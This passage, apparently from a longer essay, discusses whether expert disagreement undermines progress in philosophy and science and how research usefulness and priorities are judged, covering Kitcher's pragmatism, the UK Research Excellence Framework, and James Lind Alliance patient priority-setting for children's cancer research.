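Unresolved disagreements may not be so rare among the big questions in science. Olson, in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, points out that biologists have no generally accepted account of how life on Earth began, and that their estimates of when it began are uncertain by hundreds of millions of years. Physicists have not reconciled general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics. These examples are also a reason to trust scientists when they do agree. Biologists are still divided about the origin of life because they lack the evidence to settle it, which suggests that they do not usually reach agreement without evidence.

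Political pressure can produce agreement in any discipline. Olson says that a consensus among scientists under Stalin's influence should not make us any more confident in what they agreed on. If a government would have enforced the same view whether or not it was true, the scientists' agreement is evidence only of what the government wanted.

### Helton's two communities

In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2024) questions whether philosophers should want to converge. She imagines two communities of philosophers, each with thousands of members and a history of centuries or longer. In the convergent community, nearly everyone agrees on the big questions. They might all think, for example, that morality is only about maximising pleasure, and write many books about which version of this view is best. In the divergent community, philosophers defend almost every possible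 position, including that they do not exist, and no consensus lasts for long.

Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the convergent community, though she leaves open what it is. The divergent one might be ideal, for all we know. She considers whether this reaction is just distrust of the unfamiliar, but many philosophers are embarrassed by their field's disagreements and want it to change. People may also assume that someone is enforcing the agreement, but Helton still finds it suspicious when she specifies that everyone in the community thinks freely. She would not mind if compelling arguments led a small group to agree, since that is just a school of thought, but she would not say the same of thousands of people over centuries.

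Helton responds to the objection that the convergent community could be ideal even though we cannot imagine how. She replies that Leonardo da Vinci could draw flying machines long before anyone could build one, whereas we cannot imagine even roughly how our philosophical methods would lead to such wide agreement, however much we improved them. If the agreement could be ideal anyway, she thinks the likely explanation is that our methods are completely wrong for the task.

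So either lasting agreement on this scale is a sign that a philosophical community is defective in some way, or philosophers are in something like a pre-scientific age, with methods that can never succeed. In an earlier draft of *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) did not choose between these possibilities. In the 2024 version, she tentatively concludes that the agreement is a sign of a defect, because she finds the alternative so unappealing. She applies this conclusion to only some areas of philosophy and takes no position on science.

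One way to resist is to accept the unappealing alternative, since it could still be true, and look for better methods. Another is to deny that the choice is forced. Helton thinks we cannot imagine convergence partly because better methods have so often given philosophers new ways to disagree. That is evidence that the methods have not produced convergence so far, but much weaker evidence that they never could. When Helton informally asked others about the convergent community, she also found that some philosophers do not share her reaction to it.

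The jury theorem also suggests a different explanation for the reaction. If thousands of people agree for centuries, we naturally suspect that each generation got its views from the previous one. This can happen without force, since students can freely absorb what their teachers believe. On this explanation, the convergent community's agreement is a problem only because its members did not reach it independently. A community of chemists who agreed for centuries that matter is made of atoms, and argued only about the details, would probably not seem strange, because we know how separate experiments could have led them to agree.

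### Whether disagreement shows a lack of progress

Even if agreement among experts is weak evidence of truth, disagreement may still be a bad sign. The main argument for this concerns epistemic peers, people who are equally able and well informed, such as philosophers who disagree about free will. When two peers disagree, at least one is mistaken, and neither has a special reason to think it is the other. If a whole field is evenly split, its members may have to suspend judgement. In a harsher version, which Olson describes but rejects, the best explanation for lasting disagreement is that at least some experts are unreliable, and since nobody knows which ones, each should suspect herself.

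Dellsén, Lawler and Norton point out in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that even if widespread disagreement prevents knowledge, it counts against progress only if progress requires knowledge or justified belief. Cappelen rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that widespread disagreement prevents knowledge. On his view, one person finding the answer is enough, just as a search for a gold coin succeeds when one member of the party finds it. But if half the party had equally good eyesight, looked at the object and said it was a brass button, the finder would have reason to doubt that it was the coin. Cappelen relies on Thomas Kelly's argument that disagreement does not require philosophers to suspend judgement about everything. Yet Dellsén and colleagues note that Kelly grants that, on the standard views about disagreement between peers, philosophers should suspend judgement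 on questions where opinion is about evenly divided.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* gives a better reply, comparing membership in the right group of researchers to attendance at the right school. A child whose school teaches science is lucky if she could easily have gone to one that taught creationism, but she still learns science. Similarly, a group of researchers with a reliable method might know the answer to a big question even though rival groups reject that answer. This shows that knowledge can exist in a divided field, but it does not help an outsider work out which group has it.

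Dellsén and colleagues mainly object to the idea that progress requires knowledge or justification. In a young field where one theory after another has failed, researchers have good reason to doubt the latest theory, so they may not be justified in believing it. But if the theory is correct, it would be strange to say they have made no progress, especially after so many failures. Someone who thinks progress is the growth of knowledge could call this a lucky guess. Dellsén and colleagues would answer that evidence and argument promote progress but do not constitute it.

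They also consider the argument that a divided field has no answer of its own, just as a department whose members all want to hire different people has not chosen anyone. Suppose a field has an answer once 80 percent of its experts accept it. If support for the correct answer rises from 75 to 85 percent, the field gains an answer, but if support rises from 65 to 75 percent, the field still has none. Calling only the first increase progress would be arbitrary, since the same number of people have learned something in both cases.

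Some scientists nevertheless judge their own fields by convergence. In 2012 the cognitive scientists Khemlani and Johnson-Laird called a long disagreement over theories of reasoning "a small disaster". They wrote that if psychologists could not converge on one theory, thirty years of research had either failed or made very little progress. Olson thinks this test is too strict. Biologists disagree about how life began and physicists about quantum gravity, but genetics was clearly an advance on Darwin's original theory, and general relativity was an advance on Newton. Experts can also disagree within a wider agreement. John Rawls and Robert Nozick had very different views of economic justice, but both accepted liberal democracy and thought of citizens as free and equal.

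People can keep disagreeing even when they all reason well. Kelly and Sarah McGrath, whose work Helton discusses, argue that people who start with different assumptions can follow the rules of probability perfectly when they revise their beliefs and still never agree. Billon and Vellozzo (2022) knew of no direct argument, in philosophy or elsewhere, that disputes are pointless merely because they persist.

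Disagreement does make progress harder to recognise. Dellsén and colleagues argue that if progress means enabling people to understand more, publishing a clear defence of the correct moral theory would be progress even if it only made opponents more stubborn. But readers who see experts contradicting each other will not know which article to trust, so many will suspend judgement and learn nothing. An outsider's main difficulty in judging a divided field is that, although it may have made a lot of progress, she cannot tell which of its members made it.

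### Agreement as a basis for shared work

Agreement also lets researchers build on each other's results without checking everything again. Dellsén and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the hard sciences make more progress than philosophy, if they do. Scientists can agree on an answer and move on, while philosophers keep spending time on the old question. But a field that agrees on a completely wrong answer may be held back more than one that is still arguing.

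*Are Philosophers Absurd?* asks why philosophers divide up their work like scientists when they are so reluctant to rely on each other's results. For example, someone who thinks that consequences make an action right has to ask which consequences matter. If the answer is well-being, she has to ask what well-being consists of and how to measure it. Each of these questions has a large literature and leads to narrower questions. Philosophers divide the original question so that they can combine the answers later, but they cannot do this if each of them has to work out every answer afresh. They then risk spending years on papers that few people read and nobody builds on.

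The paper argues that philosophers can reasonably rely on each other within a research tradition. A philosopher should not settle what makes actions right by asking a colleague, because another colleague would probably give a different answer. But someone who studies voting rules can trust another specialist's proof if both accept the same axioms. Similarly, a philosopher who judges policies by their effect on welfare can use a like-minded colleague's analysis of a healthcare programme. A research tradition can therefore make progress while the field is still divided. However, rival traditions contradict each other, so most are probably wrong, and the paper accepts that any given philosopher is probably working in a mistaken one. Her work may still help someone else find the right answer.

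Agreement within a research tradition can help its members divide their work even when it is poor evidence of truth. People who reject the tradition's assumptions usually work elsewhere, so those who remain tend to accept them. If 95 percent of members share an assumption, an outsider learns how easily they can work together, but very little about whether the assumption is correct.

Researchers save time by trusting one another's results, but a researcher who takes a result on trust has not judged it independently. If 99 researchers rely on one laboratory's measurement, their agreement is no better evidence than the measurement itself. They could all repeat the measurement, but then they would lose the time they had saved. A sensible compromise is for a few laboratories to repeat the measurements that many others depend on. An outsider can learn more from those few repetitions than from the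 number of researchers who accept the result.

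## What usefulness to the public means and how it is measured

By the usefulness standard, a field can progress while its experts keep disagreeing, as long as its work helps people outside the field. The best-known version of this idea is Philip Kitcher's pragmatic progress.

### Progress without a final goal

Kitcher calls progress pragmatic when people start from a problem they have now and find some relief from it. He contrasts this with teleological progress, a journey toward a destination, which is how many people picture progress. His example of pragmatic progress is a student pianist who evens out her trills and comes to understand the structure of the pieces she plays. Each step has its own aim, and she gets better at the piano though there is no state of perfect playing that she is approaching.

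Choi traces how Kitcher came to this view. In 1993 Kitcher defined scientific progress by goals that all people share or ought to share. In 2001 he proposed that ideal representatives of the whole society should choose the goals, an arrangement he called well-ordered science. By 2015 he thought it was a mistake to define progress by a fixed set of goals, because scientists may advance toward one while retreating from another, and he saw no way of doing "the accounting". He now held that scientists progress by addressing significant questions, which become significant because of the challenges that particular groups of people face. In a 2021 book on moral progress, he explained that breaking with teleology meant having no goal for the whole sequence of steps. Choi argues that Kitcher gave up only fixed goals, since the pianist still has aims, although Kitcher sometimes writes as if he had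 given up goals altogether.

Local goals make usefulness easier to measure, because we only have to compare one group's situation before and after. But if a new pesticide raises farmers' harvests and kills the fish that people downstream depend on, someone still has to weigh the farmers' gain against the other group's loss.

Kitcher has also widened his idea of a problem. In *Reply to Commentators* (2024), he accepts the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's point that some problems are "latent", meaning that nobody has complained about them yet. Once a philosopher describes such a problem, people can recognise that something was wrong before. Counting latent problems allows researchers to get credit for helping people who didn't already know what was troubling them. But it also makes it easier to claim to have solved a problem nobody had, and Kitcher admits that he has no adequate account of how to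 identify genuine latent problems.

### Kitcher's case against academic philosophy

Kitcher begins *What's the Use of Philosophy?* (2023) with a story about musicians who come to care only about technical exercises. They hold contests in which one pianist plays "Multi-Scale 937" in under seven minutes and ten seconds, and they look down on anyone who still performs Beethoven. Eventually nobody outside the profession listens to them. Kitcher worries that his own field, English-speaking philosophy, is in a similar position.

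Kitcher accepts that research may use technical language outsiders cannot follow, as molecular biology does. But a biologist who measures one molecule in one kind of cell can say how her result might combine with others to explain how a whole organism develops from a fertilised egg. She also has reason to expect a firm answer, because colleagues have answered similar questions before. Kitcher thinks philosophers are rarely in this position. They divide a large question into smaller ones, keep disagreeing about those, and divide them again.

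Under this argument, usefulness depends partly on convergence, because specialists have to agree on a technical result before others can build on it. They do not have to agree on everything, though. Quantum mechanics has been successful in practice even though physicists still disagree about how to interpret it.

Kitcher thinks philosophers can also help people without producing firm results. They have sometimes helped start new sciences, which he calls midwifery. They can draw on many fields to give readers a better understanding of the world and their place in it, which he calls synthetic philosophy. He says reading Kant changed Goethe's perspective in this way. Even some technical work passes his test. He admires an article by Amia Srinivasan because it shows that people can know someone is prejudiced without being able to explain how they know, and he would like this to be widely accepted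 in legal settings.

It is hard to check whether a new perspective on life has helped anyone. Schliesser (2024), in *Synthetic Philosophy*, worries that Kitcher's approach could bring back the romantic picture of the philosopher as a genius who combines disciplines. Schliesser wants synthetic philosophers to work with a general theory, such as game theory, that they can teach to others and apply in several sciences. One of his examples is Kevin Dorst's use of probability theory to show that rational people can become polarised in predictable ways when evidence is hard to interpret. Social scientists who study polarisation can examine and use that argument.

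### Setiya's and Brake's answers

The philosopher Kieran Setiya reviewed Kitcher's book in the London Review of Books in 2023, and the two then argued in its letters pages. Setiya thinks Kitcher is wrong about the state of the field. The *New York Times* was already calling philosophy "arcane" in 1977, though Kitcher looks back to the 1970s as a time when philosophers were closer to other disciplines. In the few years before the review, about 10 percent of advertised philosophy jobs were in the technical areas Kitcher criticises most, compared with more than 30 percent in moral, social and political philosophy. Kitcher replied that more philosophers now write for the public, but that technical work has become even narrower.

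Setiya's main objection is that it is philistine to demand that philosophy always meet practical needs. In his example, "the cup is on the saucer" and "the saucer is underneath the cup" seem to describe the same fact, yet being on top of something is very different from being underneath it. If there is only one relation here, it seems arbitrary to call it one rather than the other. Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein were obsessed with questions like this, which have no practical purpose. Setiya thinks they are worth asking for their own sake, just as music is worth playing even if it does nothing for people who don't care about it.

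Kitcher answered that we cannot investigate everything. He asked how Setiya would feel if biomedical researchers suspended their current work for fifty years to record how many steps people take each day. Setiya agreed that researchers must choose, but he denied that practical questions must always come first. Kitcher said he had never claimed that they must, since the great synthetic works of the past did more than solve practical problems.

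Setiya gives a good reason not to treat usefulness as the only kind of progress. His argument is weaker as a case for public funding, because taxpayers who have no interest in the cup and saucer can reasonably ask what they get for their money. Some of the work he defends may still be useful. He says people outside philosophy are often fascinated by how words relate to the world, and satisfying their curiosity benefits them. Work that satisfies only the specialists who do it does not count as progress under the usefulness standard.

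Brake (2017) argues in *Making Philosophical Progress* that critics judge philosophy by too narrow a set of "core" questions. She thinks philosophers also make progress when they invent new tools for thinking about the world and when they widen their topics to include more of what matters. In her view, the narrow picture of the field also explains why philosophers fail to reach the general public. She would drop the distinction between core and marginal questions, and Kitcher has come to agree. She expects a more open field to attract a wider range of people, whose different perspectives would make philosophers more objective and help them find true answers.

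Widening a field's topics doesn't count as progress on Chalmers's measure of convergence, because the measure covers only the questions that were big at the start of the period. If philosophers ignored an important part of life for centuries and then began to study it, they would score nothing until they agreed about one of the old questions. Brake has found a real gap in the measure, but new topics improve a field only if they matter, so her proposal still needs a way to tell which ones do.

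### What a judgement of usefulness has to specify

"This research is useful" is too vague a claim to measure. Anyone who makes it has to say which members of the public benefit, what the benefit is, over what period, and compared with what would have happened anyway.

People who don't specify whom research should benefit often assume that it helps everyone. Several letters in Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Benefits From Science?* (2020) dispute this. They respond to an essay by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, who argued that American science policy makes inequality worse. Some innovations bring profits to investors and cheaper goods to customers but put poorer workers out of a job. One correspondent adds that publicly funded health research often concentrates on expensive treatments and on the chronic diseases of rich countries. Such research may help many people, but someone who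 considered only patients in rich countries would rate it much higher than someone who considered patients everywhere.

Engineering companies have used mereology, the philosophical study of parts and wholes, to classify components. Before counting this in philosophy's favour, Kitcher wants to know whether it benefited the public beyond raising the manufacturers' profits. Counting the companies that use mereology would not answer this question, because use is only a proxy measure, a measurable stand-in for public benefit.

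When people judge usefulness, the step they most often neglect is comparing the result with what would have happened anyway. In his letters to the London Review of Books, Kitcher says that philosophers who claim to have helped another field must show that its researchers would not have reached the same idea as quickly without the philosophers' help.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a cheap test for a contaminant in drinking water. Every water company adopts it, and it prevents 1,000 illnesses a year for the next twenty years, or 20,000 in all. But a second laboratory would have published the same test six months later. The first laboratory's work therefore prevented only the 500 illnesses that would have occurred during those six months. In general, if a result prevents *b* illnesses a year and would otherwise have arrived *d* years later, the work that produced it prevented *b* × *d* illnesses.

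| When someone else would have published the test (invented figures) | Illnesses the first laboratory prevented |
|---|---|
| Six months later | 500 |
| Five years later | 5,000 |
| Not within twenty years | 20,000 |

Suppose the first laboratory could have spent the same money on a water filter for one rural district. The filter would have prevented 200 illnesses a year, and nobody else would have developed it for ten years. Over those ten years it would have prevented 2,000 illnesses, four times as many as the test, even though far fewer people would have used it.

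However, nobody can observe when the second laboratory would have finished. If there was an even chance that it would have published after six months, and the test would otherwise have taken ten more years, the first laboratory's expected contribution is 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 10,000, or 5,250 illnesses. That is more than ten times the original estimate, although only the guess about the second laboratory's prospects has changed.

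The comparison also gives a different result for a whole field. If nobody outside the field would have found the test within twenty years, the field prevented all 20,000 illnesses, although the first laboratory prevented only 500 and the second none. We therefore cannot measure a field's achievement by adding up each project's contribution. Imagining a single project missing helps us choose between projects, but to judge whether the field is worth having, we need to imagine the whole field missing.

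### The Research Excellence Framework

The UK's Research Excellence Framework, or REF, is the largest attempt to grade the usefulness of research. The UK's higher education funding bodies use its results to decide how to share out about £2 billion a year among universities. Since the 2014 exercise, they have graded "impact" as well as the quality of the research. They define impact as an effect on, change in or benefit to the economy, society, culture, public policy, health, the environment or quality of life, beyond academia. Impact made up 20 percent of a university's overall result in 2014 and 25 percent in 2021, and the funding bodies plan to keep it at 25 percent in 2029.

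Universities submit case studies of a few pages that describe a piece of research, what changed because of it and the evidence for the change. Panels of academics and people from outside universities grade them from one star to four, or leave them unclassified if they fall short. The panels consider reach, meaning how widely the benefits spread among the people who could have had them, and significance, meaning how much difference the research made to those people. A treatment for a rare disease can therefore score well if it greatly helps most people with the disease.

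The rules allow the beneficiaries to be anywhere in the world. For the 2021 exercise, the impact had to occur between August 2013 and the end of 2020 and come from research done since 2000. The research must also have made a "distinct and material contribution", such that without it the impact would not have happened or would have been much smaller. But universities do not have to estimate how soon someone else would have produced the same result. The laboratory with the water test could show that every water company used its test and probably get a high grade, even though it prevented only 500 illnesses.

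Universities also choose which cases to submit and pick their best. In 2014 the panels gave 44 percent of the impact work four stars and another 40 percent three stars. We can use these grades to judge the best examples, but not the usefulness of the average project. We can learn even less from them about harm, because no university has a reason to submit a case study of research that made people worse off.

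For *The Nature, Scale and Beneficiaries of Research Impact* (2015), researchers at King's College London and the company Digital Science analysed 6,679 of the 2014 case studies and found more than 3,700 different routes from a type of research to a type of impact. Universities had reported figures so inconsistently that the researchers doubted anyone could develop reliable numerical measures of impact from them. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, estimated that universities had spent about £55 million preparing the impact part of their submissions. The REF gives funders a reasoned way to compare individual cases, but its grades, even taken together, do not measure how much good a field has done.

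### Uses that nobody foresaw

In his 1939 essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the American educator Abraham Flexner argued that scientists often do the most good when they are not trying to be useful. He recalled telling the businessman George Eastman that Guglielmo Marconi deserved little credit for inventing radio. James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz had already done the essential work on electromagnetic waves without any practical purpose, and Flexner thought someone was bound to invent the radio after that. He was judging each contribution against what would have happened without it, and this comparison favoured the researchers who had ignored usefulness.

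In *Philip Kitcher's Purge of Philosophy*, Williamson (2024) makes a similar argument against Kitcher. The mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in the uselessness of number theory, which later became important in cryptography. Williamson says that if Hardy had needed to promise practical benefits, he would probably have worked on easier problems that were no help to cryptographers. Philosophers have had similar successes. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka published a formal logic of knowledge to explore questions such as whether people who know something must also know that they know it. Economists and computer scientists later used versions of it to study groups whose members know different things.

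Kitcher accepts the Hintikka example but denies that it justifies letting philosophers work on whatever they like. He says we need to know how often such unexpected successes happen. If they are rare, it would be better to encourage philosophers to work with the fields they hope to help than to wait for them. Mathematicians earned the freedom to choose their own problems in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when their apparently pointless puzzles led to calculus and transformed physics. Kitcher doubts that philosophers have a comparable record, and he suspects that most of their unexpected successes come from areas that produce new formal methods, as Hintikka's logic did.

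Kitcher is right to ask how often benefits occur, but their size matters too, because one result as valuable as modern cryptography could justify the research behind a great many results that nobody uses. Defenders of pure research also have to consider how soon computer scientists would have developed a logic of knowledge without Hintikka. Neither side has the figures needed to settle the dispute.

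The objection is about choosing research in advance. Someone who judges usefulness afterwards can give Hardy full credit for helping cryptographers, if they look back far enough. A rule like the REF's, which counted only research done within about the previous twenty years, would have missed most of that help. As a compromise, Bozeman suggests that a separate agency pay for research done purely out of curiosity, much as governments pay for museums, without having to show that the research was useful. One letter in Issues in Science and Technology supports this idea, while another points out that someone would still have to decide how much money the agency should get.

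### Useful knowledge in the service of bad aims

Research can also be useful to people who want to do harm. To avoid counting such research as progress, the usefulness standard covers only problems that people have reason to care about, and Choi requires good aims. He counts achieving a bad aim as regress, so a team trying to develop a deadlier nerve gas regresses further the more it succeeds.

But good aims are not enough to make research useful. Chemists set out to make a safer fluid for refrigerators and succeeded with chlorofluorocarbons, but these gases later damaged the ozone layer. By Choi's definition, the chemists made progress when they achieved their aim. The usefulness standard must also count the damage, whether or not anyone intended it.

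The same knowledge can serve both good and bad aims. Learning to split the atom made both nuclear power stations and bombs possible, so we cannot judge the discovery by its usefulness without weighing one against the other. Choi does not say which aims are good. He mentions Darrell Rowbottom's view that an aim is good for a person if it promotes or forms part of what that person values. On that view, a new weapon could be progress for the army that owns it and regress for the people it threatens, and there would be no further fact about whether it was progress overall.

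## Who decides which problems matter

Measuring whether experts are converging requires a list of questions on which they ought to agree. This list usually comes from the experts themselves, as in Chalmers's measure and the PhilPapers surveys. Outsiders then don't have to judge a subject they don't know, but the field's members decide what they will be judged on. If cancer specialists never ask how to make a hospital stay bearable for a child, that omission won't count against them in any survey of their opinions.

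### How a research tradition chooses its problems

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists who share a research tradition spend most of their time on "puzzles", his term for problems that the tradition gives them reason to think they can solve. They put other problems aside as metaphysical, as belonging to another discipline, or as too difficult to be worth the time. Kuhn mentioned a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as urgent problems that are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He thought scientists advance quickly partly because they can ignore such problems. If so, some of a field's record of success comes from how its members choose their problems.

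Laudan tried to spell out how scientists weigh problems in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). On his account, we judge a theory by adding up the importance of the problems it solves and subtracting the importance of the difficulties it creates. In symbols:

effectiveness = *S* − *A* − *C*

*S* is the total weight of the observations the theory explains, and *A* is the weight of the anomalies, the observations that count against it. *C* is the weight of its conceptual problems, such as a conflict with another belief scientists hold.

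Newton's theory of gravity had a large conceptual problem. Published in 1687, it explained the planets' orbits and the tides, but not how the Sun pulls on a planet across empty space. Followers of Descartes believed that one body could move another only by touching it, and they supposed that whirlpools of fine matter carried the planets around the Sun. They thought Newton had left out the most important part of the explanation. Newton himself, in a letter of 1693, called it absurd that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force.

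Nobody found the missing mechanism, but during the eighteenth century physicists got used to working without one, and many came to treat attraction as a basic property of matter that needed no explanation. Suppose the observations Newton explained had a total weight of 10, the missing mechanism had a weight of 6, and there were no anomalies. The theory's effectiveness would be 10 minus 6, or 4. Once physicists gave the missing mechanism no weight, the theory's effectiveness would rise to 10, although they had learned nothing new about gravity.

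This was arguably progress, since physicists who stopped looking for whirlpools had more time for problems they could solve. But the question of what causes gravity came back with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to the theory, a mass curves the space and time around it, and changes in the curvature spread at the speed of light, so nothing acts instantly at a distance. Kuhn remarked that physicists had banished a question when they accepted Newton's theory, and that general relativity could be said to have solved it. A poll of physicists in 1800 might have found wide agreement that gravity needs no cause, and anyone who counted this convergence as progress would have been giving them credit for abandoning the question.

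Researchers have a good reason to drop a problem when they discover that it rests on a false assumption. Chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston weighs because they found that no such substance existed. Eighteenth-century physicists had made no comparable discovery when they set aside the question of what causes gravity. An outsider who sees a field abandon a question can at least ask whether its members found the question mistaken or just got tired of it.

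### Citizens, scientists and ideal deliberators

Under the usefulness standard, people outside the field help decide how much each problem matters, but at present they rarely do so directly. Ruphy (2025), in *Toward More Inclusive Science*, gives the example of France's Strategic Research Council, which proposes national research priorities. Its members are mostly eminent scientists, with a few company representatives and three elected politicians. Ruphy doubts that any of these groups can speak for the public. Scientists build careers on papers that other scientists admire, companies have little reason to study needs that bring no profit, and critics say politicians think too much about the short term.

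The choice of problems can also mislead the public even when every study is sound. Ruphy cites Justin Biddle's work on genetically modified crops. The food industry prefers to pay for research on yields, while campaigners against the crops prefer studies of environmental damage. If the industry has far more money, a government that reads all the research will know a lot about yields and little about environmental damage.

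Kitcher's well-ordered science is a proposal for who should choose research problems. He imagines representatives of every viewpoint in a society, who begin with their own wishes for research. The representatives learn from experts what research could achieve, and revise their wishes after hearing what the others need. Science is well-ordered if its institutions reliably do what these people would decide. In the definition that Choi quotes, they decide which problems to study, how researchers pursue them, and how society uses the results.

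Kitcher did not want to put research budgets to a popular vote, since voters might cut work whose value nobody had explained to them. The deliberators he imagined are better informed and more considerate than any real electorate. But nobody can find out what they would say, so two ministers with opposite budgets could each claim their support, and no poll could show which of them was right.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought scientists should govern themselves. His best-known illustration, in *The Republic of Science* (1962), is a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest if they all work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible. A supervisor who assigned the pieces in advance would slow them down. Scientists likewise read each other's results and choose their next problem accordingly.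 No scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge the neighbouring specialties, and these overlapping judgements keep standards similar across science.

Polanyi also thought it was hopeless to steer research by its expected benefits. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, but the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

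Polanyi's argument is strongest as an account of how researchers coordinate. But he compared science to a market, where producers have to satisfy customers who are not producers, while the customers in his republic are other scientists. Scientists can adjust to each other perfectly and still never work on a problem that none of them finds interesting. Polanyi also meant the argument for pure science. As Márta Fehér explains, he separated it from applied science, which aims to improve human life, so his defence of self-government does not directly apply to who should set priorities in cancer medicine. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but would moderate his main conclusions.

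Some scientists defend their independence by saying they are bad at other kinds of work. In 1955 the physicist Richard Feynman said that he and his colleagues sometimes thought about social problems but usually got nowhere, because such problems are much harder than scientific ones. Ruphy accepts that scientists may be less efficient when others choose their problems. She also sees a risk that focusing on urgent local problems will split research into unrelated questions that lead to nothing further. But she argues that these concerns don't settle who should choose, because how well researchers solve a problem is a separate question from how much it deserves public money.

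Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, wanted a way to choose between whole fields. He complained that when a panel of specialists reviews its own field, the judge, the jury and both parties to the case are usually the same people. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) he proposed two criteria that specialists can apply themselves, which are whether the field is ready for rapid progress and whether its researchers are competent. He added three that require a view from outside:

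- technological merit, or whether the results will help people build something worth having
- social merit, or whether they will improve health, security or other aspects of life
- scientific merit, or how much they help researchers in neighbouring fields

Weinberg applied these criteria to five fields. He rated molecular biology highly because he expected it to help both medicine and the rest of biology. High-energy physicists were very able and had plenty to work on, but he thought their results were remote from practical needs and from most other sciences. His test of scientific merit is useful for contested fields because a field's researchers cannot pass it just by agreeing with each other. But he gave no formula for combining the criteria, so people who accept all five criteria can still rank the same fields differently.

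### How patients and clinicians choose

Patients and clinicians in Britain have been choosing research questions together for almost twenty years, in priority-setting partnerships that follow the method of the James Lind Alliance (2021), a non-profit initiative that began in 2004. More than 150 partnerships had published their priorities by the time of Crocker and colleagues' *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (2024). Patients, carers and clinicians vote, but drug companies and researchers with no such experience of the condition do not, because they already have other ways to influence research.

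*Research priorities for children's cancer* (Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues, 2023) describes one partnership from beginning to end. A steering group of parents, professionals, charity staff and an adult survivor ran it. They invited survivors, families, friends and professionals to submit up to eight questions each, and received 1,299 questions from 488 people. The team removed 139 as out of scope. For example, they excluded a question about why research on children's cancer gets so little funding, because no study could answer it. They merged the rest into 108 questions and searched for existing evidence. Researchers had already answered four and were studying three, which left 101.

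In a second survey, 327 people (210 relatives and friends, 90 professionals and 27 patients or survivors) each chose up to 15 of these questions. Relatives and friends would have largely decided the result of a simple count, so the team ranked each group's choices separately and kept the top ten from each. The lists overlapped, which left 21 questions. Ranking the groups separately also gave one patient or survivor about as much influence as eight relatives or friends.

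The team ran a separate process for children, described in *What matters to you?* (Aldiss, Hart-Spencer and colleagues, 2023). They first asked hospital teachers to collect questions during lessons, but the teachers found that lessons were when children did not have to think about cancer. The team then made short animations and sent surveys through parents. Seventy-one children and young people replied, often with a word or two, such as "family". Eight children later met in London and voted with stickers. Their top priority was a better experience in hospital, including the food, the internet, toys and visits from family. Two of their five priorities were not on the adults' list, and adding them brought the final list to 23 questions.

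Twenty-five people met in November 2022 to choose the top ten questions. Fifteen were professionals, four were young adult survivors, and six were parents or grandparents. They had ranked the questions at home, and now discussed them in three mixed groups and combined the groups' rankings. They repeated this in new groups, then all met together. More effective and kinder treatment ranked first from the start. The last argument was about tenth place. Two survivors spoke about chronic fatigue and pain after treatment, which was in eleventh place, and the participants voted to move it up. It replaced a question about emotional support, which they thought a broader question in third place already covered. The replaced question overlapped with one of the children's five priorities.

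The James Lind Alliance acknowledges that different people on a different day might produce a different list. In this partnership, the top priority is less likely to have changed than the tenth, because all three groups of respondents had also ranked it first in the second survey. The method can also raise questions that specialists would not have asked. After an asthma partnership prioritised breathing exercises, a funder paid for a randomised trial of them.

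### What patients ask for and what researchers study

The Alliance's founders started it partly because of research on arthritis of the knee. *Consumer involvement in research is essential* (Tallon, Chard and Dieppe, 2000) reports a survey of 112 people with the condition, who used a wider range of treatments than the published research would suggest. *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (2000), by the same team, compares published studies with what patients and clinicians wanted. Most of the studies tested drugs, but patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for more drug trials and wanted better research on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease.

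In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (2015), Crowe, Fenton and colleagues repeated the comparison for many conditions. They classified the 126 treatments mentioned in 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, then the treatments in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that recruited patients in the UK and appeared in trial registers between 2003 and 2012. The table uses the figures from their later correction.

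| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostic tests | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, such as education, exercise, psychological therapy and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The gap is large, but the 59 percent exaggerates the demand for treatments other than drugs. When a priority named no particular treatment, Crowe and colleagues put it under "everything else". One such priority was to find out which treatments could reduce weight gain in people with schizophrenia, and the answer could be a drug. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the result. Katherine Cowan, for example, was an adviser to the Alliance and had co-written its guidebook. Drugs are easier to test than talking therapies, which may explain some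 of the gap.

Crowe and colleagues also describe an earlier study suggesting that who chooses the problems affects what gets studied. Iain Chalmers and his team looked at British trials that non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly chose among researchers' own proposals, and their trials were mainly about drugs, cancer and heart disease. The health departments usually picked a problem and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness.

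The newest of these comparisons, *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), checked research grants against all 23 questions from the children's cancer workshop. Thirty funders had awarded 452 grants worth nearly £113 million between January 2020 and July 2025. Studies at least partly about better and kinder treatment received £94.2 million. Five questions received no funding, including the children's top priority, a better experience in hospital.

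More than half of this period had passed before the workshop chose its top ten, so the figures cannot show that funders ignored the list. Most of the money also went to the question that patients, families and professionals had all put first. But participants had deliberately favoured questions that covered many others, and their first choice is so broad that nearly any laboratory study of a cancer drug counts as addressing it. A funder could therefore have claimed to follow the public's priorities without changing its plans. Of the 365 studies in this category, 85 percent were pre-clinical, the stage before testing on patients.

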